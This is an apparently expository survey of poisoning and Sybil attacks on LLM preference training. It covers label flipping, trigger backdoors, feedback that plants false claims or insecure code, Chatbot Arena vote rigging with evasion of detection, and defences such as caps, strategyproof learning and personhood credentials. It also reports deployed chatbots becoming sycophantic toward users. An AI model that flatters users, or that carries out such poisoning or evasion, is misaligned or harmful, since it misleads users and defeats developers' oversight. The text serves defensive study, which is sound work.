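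Other attackers had different kinds of access. In *RLHFPoison*, Jiongxiao Wang and colleagues could only flip labels. They flipped 5%, choosing pairs in which the rejected answer was much longer than the preferred one. The resulting model gave longer answers than an unpoisoned model to 73.1% of prompts. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added complete pairs, including answers written for the attack, to make a model speak well or badly of a company or group. The added pairs equaled 1% to 5% of the original data, and 18 of 24 attacks succeeded.

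In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) poisoned 3% of a preference dataset so that a trigger would make models mention a particular brand or political subject, then compared the effect on 22 models. The average success rate ranged from less than 1% to about 82% across models, so a result from one model is a poor guide to another. Larger models were not consistently safer.

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, used the same data as Rando and Tramèr but trained with DPO. They trained a clean model, used it to find the pairs with the most influence on training, and poisoned only those. By GPT-4's ratings of harmfulness, poisoning 212 chosen pairs did about as much damage as poisoning 1,700 random pairs.

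*SAFER* (2025) also reports that the choice of pairs mattered when 0.5% to 5% of preference labels were flipped. Random flips changed the reward model very little. Flips chosen by analysing the model's internal features damaged its judgement of safety but left its other judgements largely intact.

Sybils on an annotation platform could rarely choose pairs this way, because they judge whatever pairs the platform assigns them and cannot train a clean model on the whole dataset beforehand. The results for randomly chosen pairs are therefore the better guide to attacks on these platforms. Chatbot users have more choice because they write their own prompts.

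### Poisoning with thumbs up and thumbs down

To get a falsehood that they can approve, the attackers in the experiments by Hillel and colleagues write a prompt that makes the model about equally likely to give a true answer or the false one. A simplified calculation shows why even odds work best. Suppose the model has only two possible answers and gives the false one with probability p. The attacker gets to approve it in a fraction p of attempts. Each approval raises the false answer's score by an amount proportional to 1 − p, as in the softmax classifier of the 2018 experiment. The average push per attempt is then proportional to

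p(1 − p)

which is largest at p = 0.5. At p = 0.05, the attacker needs about five times as many attempts for the same push. If the model would never give the false answer, there is nothing to approve, and if it always gives it, approval adds nothing.

In response to such prompts, GPT-5 gave the false answer in 43% of trials and Qwen 2.5 (seven billion parameters) in about 47%. At Qwen's rate, an attacker needs about 430 attempts to collect 200 false answers to approve. The attacker can also use the remaining attempts by marking down the true answers.

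The main training experiments used Zephyr, another model with seven billion parameters, and KTO, a method that trains models on single answers marked good or bad. Of the 2,000 training items, ten per cent simulated the attacker's feedback, and the rest came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated answers. Hillel and colleagues then asked the model about the subject without the attacker's prompt.

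One set of false claims concerned an invented animal. The model chose the false claim over a correct statement in 5% of two-option questions before the attack and 51% afterwards. When the attacker's prompts also included the question the attack targeted, the figure rose to 65%, probably because the model learned to connect the approved answer with that question. An attacker who could put false answers directly into the training data reached 97%.

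The other tests concerned false financial news and insecure code. In the code test, the attacker rewarded programs that skip a standard security check when they connect to a website.

| Subject | False option chosen in two-option questions | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | 51% or 65% (5% before) | Little effect |
| Financial news | 80.7% (34% before) | Little effect |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

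The attacks barely changed scores on a general knowledge test, so a developer relying on such a test would not have noticed the manipulation.

### Where the attack was weak

A two-option question is a mild test because it includes the false claim, and the model only has to pick it. After the weaker attack involving the invented animal, the model chose the correct statement about 50% of the time, about as often as it would by guessing, though it had almost always chosen correctly before.

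When Hillel and colleagues asked open questions, as people normally do, the model usually gave answers it had learned before the attack, both about the invented animal and about the news. This held for training sets of up to 5,000 items with up to 40% poisoned. In a preliminary test with 10,000 items, half of them poisoned, the model gave false answers to 16% of open questions. An attack that requires 5,000 votes, making up half of all feedback, for a 16% success rate is not much of a threat to a large service.

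The code attack worked much better in open use, where 60% of the programs contained the flaw. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to make it assert something new. Programs that skip the security check are common enough that the model's training data would include many of them. This fits the formula for the tuned model in the previous section, where the starting model's probabilities multiply the effect of the reward. Votes can therefore easily change which of two common behaviours the model favours, but they must greatly increase the probability of a very unlikely answer before it appears in the output.

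The effects were also much smaller under DPO. With 2,000 items, 10% of them poisoned, the figure for the false claim about the animal was 11% in two-option questions and 5% in open answers. The paper does not make clear whether 11% is the rate itself or the increase over the untrained model. Hillel and colleagues call the results comparable to those for KTO, but 11% is far below 51% or 65%. The DPO results show little more than that the attack is not completely specific to KTO.

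The researchers ran all of these experiments on their own computers and did not poison any public chatbot. Commercial services may filter feedback in ways that outsiders cannot test.

### User ratings in deployed models

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, because the updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists OpenAI's account of the episode as the official post-mortem. Hillel and colleagues cite the same account as an example of a provider periodically updating its models with user feedback. They write that such disclosures have revealed risks of this practice, including sycophancy.

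*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) gives a more detailed account of another production chatbot. Its developers trained a model to predict whether a user would give an answer a thumbs up, and the model's scores largely agreed with those of their ordinary reward model. But users tend to press the button at the end of a conversation, when thanks and compliments are common, so the predictor learned to reward flattery. Users also seldom rate a clarifying question and wait for the final answer instead, so the predictor scored long answers above useful questions.

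After a failed experiment, the developers stopped training the chatbot directly on these predictions. They still use the predictions as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers, so ordinary users' votes continue to influence the chatbot, though less directly.

Both cases show that ratings from ordinary users can change the behavior of models in public use, though neither involved an attacker. The bias was widespread among honest users in both, so the cases provide little evidence about how many votes a single person would need to cause such a change.

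### The number of false votes or their share

Large services are well protected if an attack requires a fixed share of the data to be false, because the attacker then needs more accounts as the number of honest users grows, but their size doesn't protect them if a fixed number of false votes is enough.

Most of the early experiments cannot show whether the effect of poisoning depends on the share of poisoned pairs or on their number. Rando and Tramèr, for example, raised the share in a dataset of fixed size, so the number rose with it. Fu and colleagues report a log-linear relationship between the share and the effect, which leaves the same question open.

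In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separately varied the number of poisoned samples and their share of the training data, using documents and example answers instead of votes. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and added documents designed to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

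They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an existing model to answer harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the harmless clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. In another test, further training on clean data alone weakened a backdoor, but slowly.

The financial news experiment by Hillel and colleagues gives a similar result for user feedback. With 100 poisoned items among 10,000 clean ones, the model chose the false headline in 73% of two-option questions, compared with 34% without poisoning. There were 100 clean items for each poisoned one, compared with nine in the main tests, but the extra dilution did not weaken the attack much. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because the poisoned items all push the model in one direction, while most clean feedback concerns other matters and does not counter them.

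The reward formula from the previous section supports this explanation, because the result depends on the ratio of false to honest votes on the same question. In that section's example, 50 false votes reversed the result among 100 honest raters, and adding a million votes about cooking would not change that. A trigger phrase that appears nowhere else is an extreme case, because no honest examples with that phrase offset the false ones. Souly and colleagues increased the number of clean examples a hundredfold, but those examples were harmless requests, which have little to do with whether the model should refuse harmful ones.

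Attacks without a trigger fit the same pattern. When Pathmanathan and colleagues flipped labels without changing the prompts, honest labels on similar prompts counteracted the false ones. Flipping a carefully chosen 25% of the labels had about the same effect as flipping 50% at random, whereas a random 4% or 5% had been enough with a trigger. The random flips in *SAFER* probably failed because honest labels outweighed them, by 19 to 1 even when 5% of the labels were flipped.

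The outcome seems to depend on the number of votes the attacker casts when few honest people vote on a subject, and on the attacker's share of the votes when many do. None of these experiments tested this directly by adding honest votes that contradict the attacker's. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) analyzes mathematically how many poisoned samples an attack on RLHF or DPO requires.

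The difference is large when measured in accounts. Suppose a developer uses at most ten votes from each account. The table shows how many accounts the attacker needs if 200 false votes always suffice, and if the attack requires 0.5% or 5% of all votes.

| Votes in the training set | 200 false votes | 0.5% of votes | 5% of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 accounts | 5 accounts | 50 accounts |
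| 100,000 | 20 accounts | 50 accounts | 500 accounts |
| 1,000,000 | 20 accounts | 500 accounts | 5,000 accounts |

One person could plausibly run 20 accounts by hand. Five thousand would require automation or a commercial supplier of accounts.

The first column assumes that every false vote reaches the training set. If a service collects 100 million votes but trains on a random million of them, only one false vote in a hundred is used. The attacker then has to cast about 20,000 votes from 2,000 accounts to get 200 into the training data. With random sampling, the attacker's share of all collected votes matters even where a fixed number of false votes is enough to change the model.

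### Rigging the Chatbot Arena ranking

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks language models by users' votes. A user enters a prompt, two unnamed models answer, and the user picks the better answer. The site then reveals the models' names and uses the Bradley-Terry formula to calculate each model's rating from all the votes. Developers advertise high positions, so they have a commercial reason to cheat. Anyone can vote, and an attacker who votes under many identities is carrying out a Sybil attack in the original sense.

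Huang, Nasr and colleagues showed in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) that hiding the models' names offers little protection. On suitable prompts, a simple classifier that counts the words in an answer could tell with more than 95% accuracy whether it came from a chosen model. An attacker can enter such prompts, vote for the chosen model whenever it appears, and otherwise abstain.

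One simulation of vote manipulation used about 1.7 million real votes. Most pairs of answers do not include the attacker's chosen model, so the attacker has to enter many more prompts than votes.

| Change in rank | Votes | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 3rd to 4th | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Huang and colleagues write that moving a model by one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, which is true in most of their cases. However, pushing the third-placed model down to fourth took more than 3,000, and lifting the fourth-placed model to third took 1,236. The number varies because the gaps between neighbouring ratings differ and because a model with many honest votes is harder to move. The low-ranked models had fewer votes and needed only about 30% as many false votes on average.

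*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use almost every prompt to promote a chosen model. Because the formula fits all ratings together, a vote between two models also affects the others. Suppose an attacker promoting model T has to judge C against D. If T has often beaten C, a vote for C makes those wins count for more, so T's rating rises too. The same vote lowers D's rating, which helps if D ranks just above T.

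In an idealised simulation where the attacker knew every model's name, 20,000 rigged votes of this kind raised a model by about ten places on average. Voting only when the chosen model appeared raised it by about four. This method still raised the chosen model by five or six places when that model never appeared. Adding 100,000 honest votes reduced the gains by only about one place. Min and colleagues report that hundreds of votes can improve a ranking, but most of their tests used far more.

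In a more realistic simulation with 25 models and about 23,000 earlier votes, the attacker had to recognise the models from their answers. The average gain was five places for an attacker with access to the earlier votes and three for one who could see only the public ratings.

### What protects the ranking

Huang and colleagues express the price of an attack as

cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × a + N × b + d

where N is the number of prompts or votes, m the number allowed per account, a the price of an account, b the cost of each action and d the cost of building the classifier, which they put at $440. The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up, so ⌈N/m⌉ is the number of Sybils. Without a limit per account, one account is enough and the whole attack costs little more than the classifier.

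To move the fifth-placed model to first place, an attacker limited to 100 prompts per account would need 2,060 accounts. At $1 each, the price that Mozaffari and colleagues assumed for fake clients, the accounts would add only about $2,000 to the cost of the attack. Huang and colleagues suggested ignoring or discounting votes on prompts that have been used before, which would cost the attacker more. Their classifier has to be trained separately for each prompt, at about $2.20, so the same attack would then cost more than $450,000.

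That estimate depends on their classifier being weak. Min and colleagues trained a larger classifier that also worked on prompts it had not seen. It identified the correct model out of 25 about 79% of the time, which was enough to raise the chosen models' ranks. Against this kind of classifier, requiring new prompts would add much less to the price of an attack.

The site can also look for accounts with unusual voting patterns. A statistical test caught attackers who voted at random when their chosen model was absent, but it missed those who followed the public ranking instead, because their votes resembled other users' votes. Huang and colleagues propose publishing slightly falsified ratings to expose anyone who copies them, though this makes the published ranking less accurate.

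Min and colleagues tested similar defences. By casting about 20% of their votes normally, an attacker lowered the detection rate to 20% and lost less than 15% of the gain in rank. Because one person may have many accounts, the researchers also tried a rule that discards any vote that strongly contradicts past results, whichever account cast it. Even in its strictest form, the rule left the attacker with a gain of six or seven places. It also discards honest votes for a model that has improved or is good at an unusual task.

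Both groups warned Chatbot Arena in 2024. The site already had protection against bots, limits on how often people could vote, and some detection of malicious users. By January 2025 it was adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to distinguish people from programs. Its operators said they knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking. None of these measures stops real people from coordinating their votes, and Huang and colleagues considered it almost impossible to keep out an attacker with enough money to hire such people.

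### False votes in federated preference training

A system that trains a language model on preferences without collecting them in one place could face both Sybil clients and false votes. Jiang, Liu and Sarkar proposed such systems and tested the idea with GPT-2, a small older model, and two real datasets divided among simulated clients. They measured how well training worked and how much it was harmed by noise added for privacy. No published experiment appears to have tested an attack on this kind of system by clients with false votes.

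The closest test is in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), where clients trained a shared language model on example answers. Malicious clients used examples of refusals to make the model refuse to discuss a chosen topic. The refusal rate rose as the malicious share of clients increased from 1% to 20%. At a 10% share, however, the model refused less than 10% of the time, whether the attackers poisoned their data or their updates. An attacker facing 1,000 honest clients would need about 111 Sybils to reach that share.

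The formulas from the previous section suggest that votes on a rare subject would be easier to overturn, though nobody seems to have tested this. Suppose 100 honest clients train by federated DPO, but only five of them have votes on a particular medicine. Each of the five has 100 such votes, 70 for answer A and 30 for answer B, for totals of 350 and 150. Two Sybils with 100 votes each for B produce a tie, and a third puts B ahead. If all 100 clients had such votes, a tie would take 40 Sybils. This calculation assumes that averaging updates is equivalent to training on the pooled votes, which is usually only approximately true.

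### Which experiments varied the number of identities

Most of these experiments poisoned a certain amount of data without asking how many identities supplied it.

| What the tests varied | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Share of poisoned preference data | *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Pathmanathan and colleagues, Fu and colleagues, *SAFER* |
| Number and share separately | Hillel and colleagues for user feedback, Souly and colleagues for documents and example answers |
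| Number of rigged votes | Huang and colleagues, Min and colleagues |
| Share of malicious clients | *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* |

Only the last row concerns how many participants one party controls, and those participants did not vote. This gap matters little for training itself, because the loss does not depend on who casts the votes.

The number of accounts matters more for detection. Two hundred approvals of the same odd claim would stand out in one account's history, while 20 accounts with ten approvals each could mix them with ordinary votes. Huang and colleagues come closest to studying this. They judged their defences by how many malicious votes an account could cast before the statistical test identified it. An attacker who knows that number can stay below it by opening more accounts, and a more sensitive test requires more of them. No experiment on preference data used in training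 has yet spread a fixed number of false votes over more and more accounts to see when a developer would stop noticing.

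## Limiting one person's weight in preference data

### Caps on each account

The simplest way to limit a rater's influence is to cap the number of votes per account. In the earlier example, 70 of 100 honest raters preferred answer A, the other 30 preferred answer B, and one person added 50 votes for B. If all 50 come from one account, a cap of one vote per account leaves A ahead by 70 to 31. If they come from 50 accounts, the cap removes none of them and B wins by 80 to 70. Giving every account the same total weight, however often it votes, fails in the same way.

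A cap still forces an attacker to use more accounts. Putting B ahead takes 41 false votes, which requires 41 accounts under a cap of one vote and five under a cap of ten. But a low cap also discards honest work. If a paid annotator judges hundreds of pairs, a cap of ten keeps only ten of those judgments.

The developer also has to know which account cast each vote. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) write in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that the preference datasets available to researchers do not reliably identify the raters. Someone who trains a model on such a dataset cannot apply a cap or check whether the original developer did.

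### Screening by agreement

Developers can also drop raters whose votes look unreliable, for instance because they often disagree with the other raters. Suppose the 30 raters in the example like blunt answers and the other 70 don't, so the two groups vote in opposite ways on every question of style. Each of the 70 then agrees with about 70% of the other raters, and each of the 30 with about 29%. A screen that requires 50% agreement removes all 30, although they voted honestly.

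If fifty Sybils vote with the smaller group, this screen removes the honest majority and keeps them. The 70 honest accounts in the majority now agree with only 46% of the other accounts, while the 30 and the Sybils agree with 53%.

Agreement among annotators can also mislead when nobody is cheating. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that stressful working conditions may shift many annotators' judgments in the same direction, which a check for agreement would not reveal. They include a plan for a pilot study.

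### Screening by consistency

A consistency test compares a rater's answers only with the same rater's other answers, so it should not flag people who consistently hold an unusual view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tried it on two public datasets: PRISM, in which people scored chatbots' answers, and PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They compared each person's scores for very similar items and found gaps of at least 15 points in 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

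Removing the least consistent annotators from PluriHarms changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of the prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators also gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. The paper's abstract presents this difference as the effect of filtering, but dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much.

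A developer who screens such data for consistency therefore also gets a stricter standard of harm, because the screen would remove many of the more lenient judgments. It would probably not single out one social group, since demographic, political and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models.

None of this hinders Sybils much. A program that votes by a fixed rule is consistent, and the screen may remove honest raters who vote against it. Suppose the 100 honest raters prefer A by 70 to 30, and 20 Sybils vote for B, so A leads by 70 to 50. If the screen removes half of the honest raters on each side and none of the Sybils, A and B tie at 35 votes each. Without the screen, a tie would have taken 40 Sybils.

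### Losses that tolerate some false votes

Another approach keeps every rater and changes the training method so that false votes do less damage. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work that assumes an attacker has manipulated a certain fraction of the data. In one version the attacker can alter both the answers and the votes, and in others the attacker can only reverse the votes.

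Guarantees of this type hold whether the false data comes from one person with many accounts or many people with one account each, because they assume a limit on the share of false data, not on the number of people submitting it. But someone who can keep opening accounts can exceed any limit. In the example, even a developer who correctly assumes that 50 votes, a third of the total, are false cannot tell whether the honest raters preferred A or B. They chose A by 70 to 30 if the false votes were for B, but B by 80 to 20 if the false votes were for A.

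Methods that correct for random mistakes can make matters worse. If each rater accidentally presses the wrong button with probability ε, the observed share q of votes for A and the true share p are related by

p − 1/2 = (q − 1/2)/(1 − 2ε)

With ε = 1/3 and 70 of 150 votes for A, the corrected share for A is 40%, down from 47%. As long as ε is below one half, this correction never changes the winner and always widens the lead. The correction suits accidental errors, which pull the vote towards a tie, but not one-sided false votes, which all favour the same answer.

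### Strategyproof learning

Kleine Buening and colleagues call a training method strategyproof if every rater does best by voting honestly, whatever the others do. Two existing methods for learning from people with different preferences are not strategyproof. With one of them, a single dishonest rater can make the resulting model almost arbitrarily bad. In the proof, the rater exaggerates a preference about a feature that nobody cares about, which gives the rater's other preferences too much influence.

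In the worst case, any completely strategyproof method with k raters achieves only 1/k of the average satisfaction that the best model would provide. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which implies that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one fixed voter, even if that means ignoring all the others, or always choose between the same two options.

The researchers therefore accept a small incentive to lie. Their method treats the reward as a weighted sum of known features of an answer, which might include its length or politeness, and works as follows:

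1. It estimates a separate set of weights from each rater's votes.
2. Around each estimate, it marks out the range of weights that the votes leave plausible.
3. For every feature, it takes the median of the raters' weights. Because each rater has a range, this gives a set of possible medians.
4. It chooses the model that does best under the least favourable weights in that set.

The median makes exaggeration useless, since a weight a thousand times too large counts no more than one just above the middle. What a rater can still gain by lying is at most of the order of

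κ√(d/n)

where d is the number of features, n the number of comparisons each rater makes, and κ a measure of how well that rater's comparisons cover the model's possible behaviour. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound. The result also requires that the model can adjust the features independently of one another.

This guarantee is defined for one rater who lies while everyone else's votes stay fixed, so it does not apply to one person who controls several of the k raters. Suppose 70 honest raters give a feature a positive weight and 30 give it a negative one. One liar can shift the median by at most one place in the ranking. If one person adds 50 Sybils with strongly negative weights, the median falls between the 25th and 26th lowest honest weights, which are both negative. The sign changes at about 40 Sybils, the same as when the developer counts votes.

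### Voting rules that make extra names useless

*Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007) studies voting when one person can vote under several identities. It considers rules that may use chance, ignore who cast which vote, and treat all options alike (neutrality). A rule is false-name-proof if no voter ever benefits from casting additional votes, and anonymity-proof if, in addition, no voter ever benefits from staying away.

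Every rule that meets these conditions has the same form. With some fixed probability, it picks an option at random and ignores the votes. Otherwise it draws two options at random. If there is at least one vote and all voters prefer the same one of the two, that option wins. If they disagree, the rule picks between the two with a fair coin flip.

With two options, A and B, let P(a, b) be the probability that A wins when A gets a votes and B gets b votes.

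- A supporter of A must not lose by voting, so P(a + 1, b) ≥ P(a, b).
- A supporter of A who has already voted must not gain from another vote, so P(a + 1, b) ≤ P(a, b) whenever a is at least 1.

Together these mean that votes for A after the first change nothing, and the same holds for B. The rule can therefore respond to the votes only when they are unanimous, because once each side has at least one vote, the probability is always P(1, 1), which is one half by neutrality.

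In the example, such a rule would decide between A and B by a coin toss, with or without the 50 false votes, and would do the same if 100 people chose A and one chose B. No method of counting votes can resist duplicates completely and still follow the majority when voters disagree, so a developer has to make extra identities hard to create or detect them.

Because a language model samples its answers at random, training it on preferences also amounts to a voting rule that uses chance. If the starting model gives both answers equal probability and β = 1, the trained model in the example gives answer A 70% of the time, the same as if it followed one of the 100 votes drawn at random. Under that rule, a voter choosing between two options can't gain by lying but can gain by voting twice.

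### When extra names cost something

Conitzer's theorem assumes that extra votes are free. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, assumed instead that each voter's first vote is free and every further vote costs c. They measured c as a fraction of what winning is worth to the voter. If an account costs $1 and a voter would pay $100 to be sure of winning, c is 0.01.

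Their rule for two options gives the leading option, say A, the probability

P(A wins) = min{1, 1/2 + c(n_A − n_B)}

when both options have votes, and lets a unanimous choice win outright. One more vote raises the probability by at most c, so it is never worth its price. Wagman and Conitzer proved that no other neutral rule that meets the same conditions follows the majority more closely.

With 70 votes against 30 and c = 0.01, A wins with probability 0.5 + 0.01 × 40, or 90%. A is certain to win once its lead reaches 1/(2c), which is 50 votes here. Close results become rarer as the number of voters grows, so if voters' preferences are independent, the probability that the majority's choice wins approaches 1. *False-name-proof voting with costs over two alternatives* (2014) extends the analysis to arbitrary costs.

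This is a much better result than the coin toss, but it depends on nobody caring too much about the outcome. Suppose a developer sets c to 0.01, but a company would pay $1,000, not $100, to have the model recommend its product. Each extra vote costs $1 for an account and raises the company's chance of winning by one percentage point, which is worth $10 to the company. It can open 90 accounts, bring the result to 120 against 70 for B, and win with certainty for $90.

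The result also fails when several people share the cost of an extra account. If ten supporters of B split it equally, each pays a tenth but gets the full increase in B's chances. Wagman and Conitzer derived the best rule that withstands such coalitions, and it is again close to a coin toss.

| Cost of an extra vote (c) | A wins, if voters act alone | A wins, if the rule must withstand coalitions |
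|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 54% | 50.1% |
| 0.01 | 90% | 50.9% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 58.6% |

The figures are for 70 votes against 30. Adding voters does not help when c = 0.01 and each voter prefers A with a probability between one third and two thirds. As the number of voters grows without limit, the rule contradicts the majority at least 49% of the time.

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of what a false vote in model training is worth to an attacker. With 70 votes for each answer and β = 0.1, one more vote for B raises its probability in the tuned model from 50% to 53.5%. An extra account is therefore worth buying if it costs less than 3.5% of what the attacker would pay to have the model always answer B. With the stronger penalty of β = 1, the increase is only about 0.35 percentage points, but honest votes also count for less.

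### Checking only some of the voters

A developer who can verify identities may not have to verify everyone's. In *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness*, Conitzer proposed looking at the votes first and then checking whether the votes in certain groups came from different people. In a majority vote, the developer only needs to check enough voters on the winning side to outnumber the votes on the losing side. If A leads by 70 to 30, the developer asks 31 of A's supporters to prove that they are different people. If all 31 do so, A has more confirmed supporters than B has votes, so the rest don't need to be checked.

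With the 50 Sybils, B leads by 80 to 70, so the developer asks 71 of B's accounts to respond. At most 31 can, one for each of the 30 honest supporters and one for the attacker. The developer deletes the 40 or more that don't respond and counts again. A now leads by 70 to at most 40, and the developer can confirm this lead by checking at most 41 of A's supporters.

This would suit a developer who wants to examine one surprising result, such as a sudden preference for a particular medicine. But many honest chatbot users would probably ignore a request to identify themselves over a button they pressed weeks earlier, and the developer would then delete their votes along with the fraudulent ones.

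### Personhood credentials

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to tell people apart without learning who they are. A personhood credential certifies that its holder is a real person who has not already received one from the same issuer.

To enrol, a person gives an issuer, such as a government office or a private organisation, evidence that is hard to fake online, for example by appearing in person or showing a passport. The issuer checks that it has not already given this person a credential, and stores as little information as possible. When the person later signs up for an online service, their phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that they hold a valid credential without revealing which one. The service sees a pseudonym that stays the same on each visit but differs from the person's pseudonyms elsewhere. The issuer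 and the services cannot link these pseudonyms through the credential, even if they pool their records.

A chatbot company could then count one vote per pseudonym on each question. The attacker with 50 accounts would need 50 credentials. For ordinary users, the credentials would be the equivalent of the licence check that Tertulino and colleagues designed for hospitals. As a possible use, Adler and colleagues mention public consultations on how AI systems should behave.

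Adler and colleagues argue that the usual checks are too weak to stop one person from posing as several. Current AI systems can solve CAPTCHAs, and virtual phone numbers are easy to obtain. The social network X requires a separate phone number for each contributor to Community Notes, where users rate one another's corrections, partly to hinder fake raters. This makes duplicate accounts more expensive but doesn't prevent them. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that the underground trade in registering accounts was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million in 2022, so the size of the trade is largely unknown.

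A person could still hold several identities by getting a credential from each issuer. Adler and colleagues want several competing issuers, because a single one would have too much power over who can take part online. If a service accepts five issuers, the 41 votes needed to put B ahead would take nine people. The service could accept only one issuer, but would then exclude anyone that issuer had turned away.

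People can also sell or lend their credentials. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear wherever one credential can be used for any number of accounts, much as bot operators already pay people a fraction of a cent to solve a CAPTCHA. Limiting the number of accounts per credential and requiring regular renewal would make these farms less profitable. No credential can prevent someone from paying 41 real people to vote for B, as businesses on Dianping paid the owners of established accounts.

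The paper also discusses objections about privacy and freedom. A government that issues credentials might force online services to hand over their records. The paper proposes designing the system so that those records do not show which credential belongs to which account. Some people may distrust an issuer that scans their bodies, and the paper replies that other issuers can rely on documents or on people who know the applicant. These answers cover only the credential. The paper acknowledges that websites can still track visitors through their browsers, and that what people tell a chatbot often reveals who they are.

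Some credentials of this kind are already in use. Adler and colleagues point to one that British Columbia issues. *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a later paper on how to design such systems, describes using iris patterns to establish that a person is unique. In October 2026, World, which verifies people biometrically, introduced tools for banks that combine cryptographic credentials with tests for a live person (Singal, 2026, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*). Its World ID is also coming to Zoom, according to Knudsen (2026, *Denne løsningen skal «bevise» at du er et menneske*).

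A bank or the host of a video call mainly needs to know that a real person is present. A developer collecting preference votes would have to use the credential to count distinct people as well as to keep out programs, because one person could vote under 50 names.

### Contracted raters and ordinary users

Most of these defences are easier to use with contracted raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write that preference labels usually come from paid annotators in managed systems, who often work as contractors or through crowdwork platforms. Whoever manages them can check their identities, select and test them, and give them the same question twice. Ghafouri and colleagues note that most preference datasets lack such repeated questions, but think even a small number would be useful.

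Contracted raters also produce enough votes for the median method. If the reward depends on d = 100 features and each rater judges n = 10,000 pairs, √(d/n) is 0.1. For a chatbot user who rates ten answers, it is about 3.2. The bound leaves out constants, so these numbers show only the difference in scale. Still, ten votes cannot determine 100 weights. Ordinary users also choose their own prompts, which makes it hard to test them for consistency. To limit their weight, a developer has to rely mainly on caps, the price of accounts and proof of personhood.

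The developer can also limit the total weight of user feedback, which does not require telling users apart. In *CharacterFlywheel*, user feedback is only one of several scores. Suppose the 100 honest raters are contracted and known to be different people, and the developer gives ordinary users a combined weight of 25 votes. Even if Sybils control that entire share, A still leads by 70 to 55. As long as the users' share is below 40 votes, Sybils cannot put B first, however many accounts they create.

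With β = 0.1, the tuned model's odds in favor of A would still fall from about 4,800:1 to about 11:1, so roughly one answer in 12 would be B. And if no one is cheating, a million users have no more say than 25 contracted raters.
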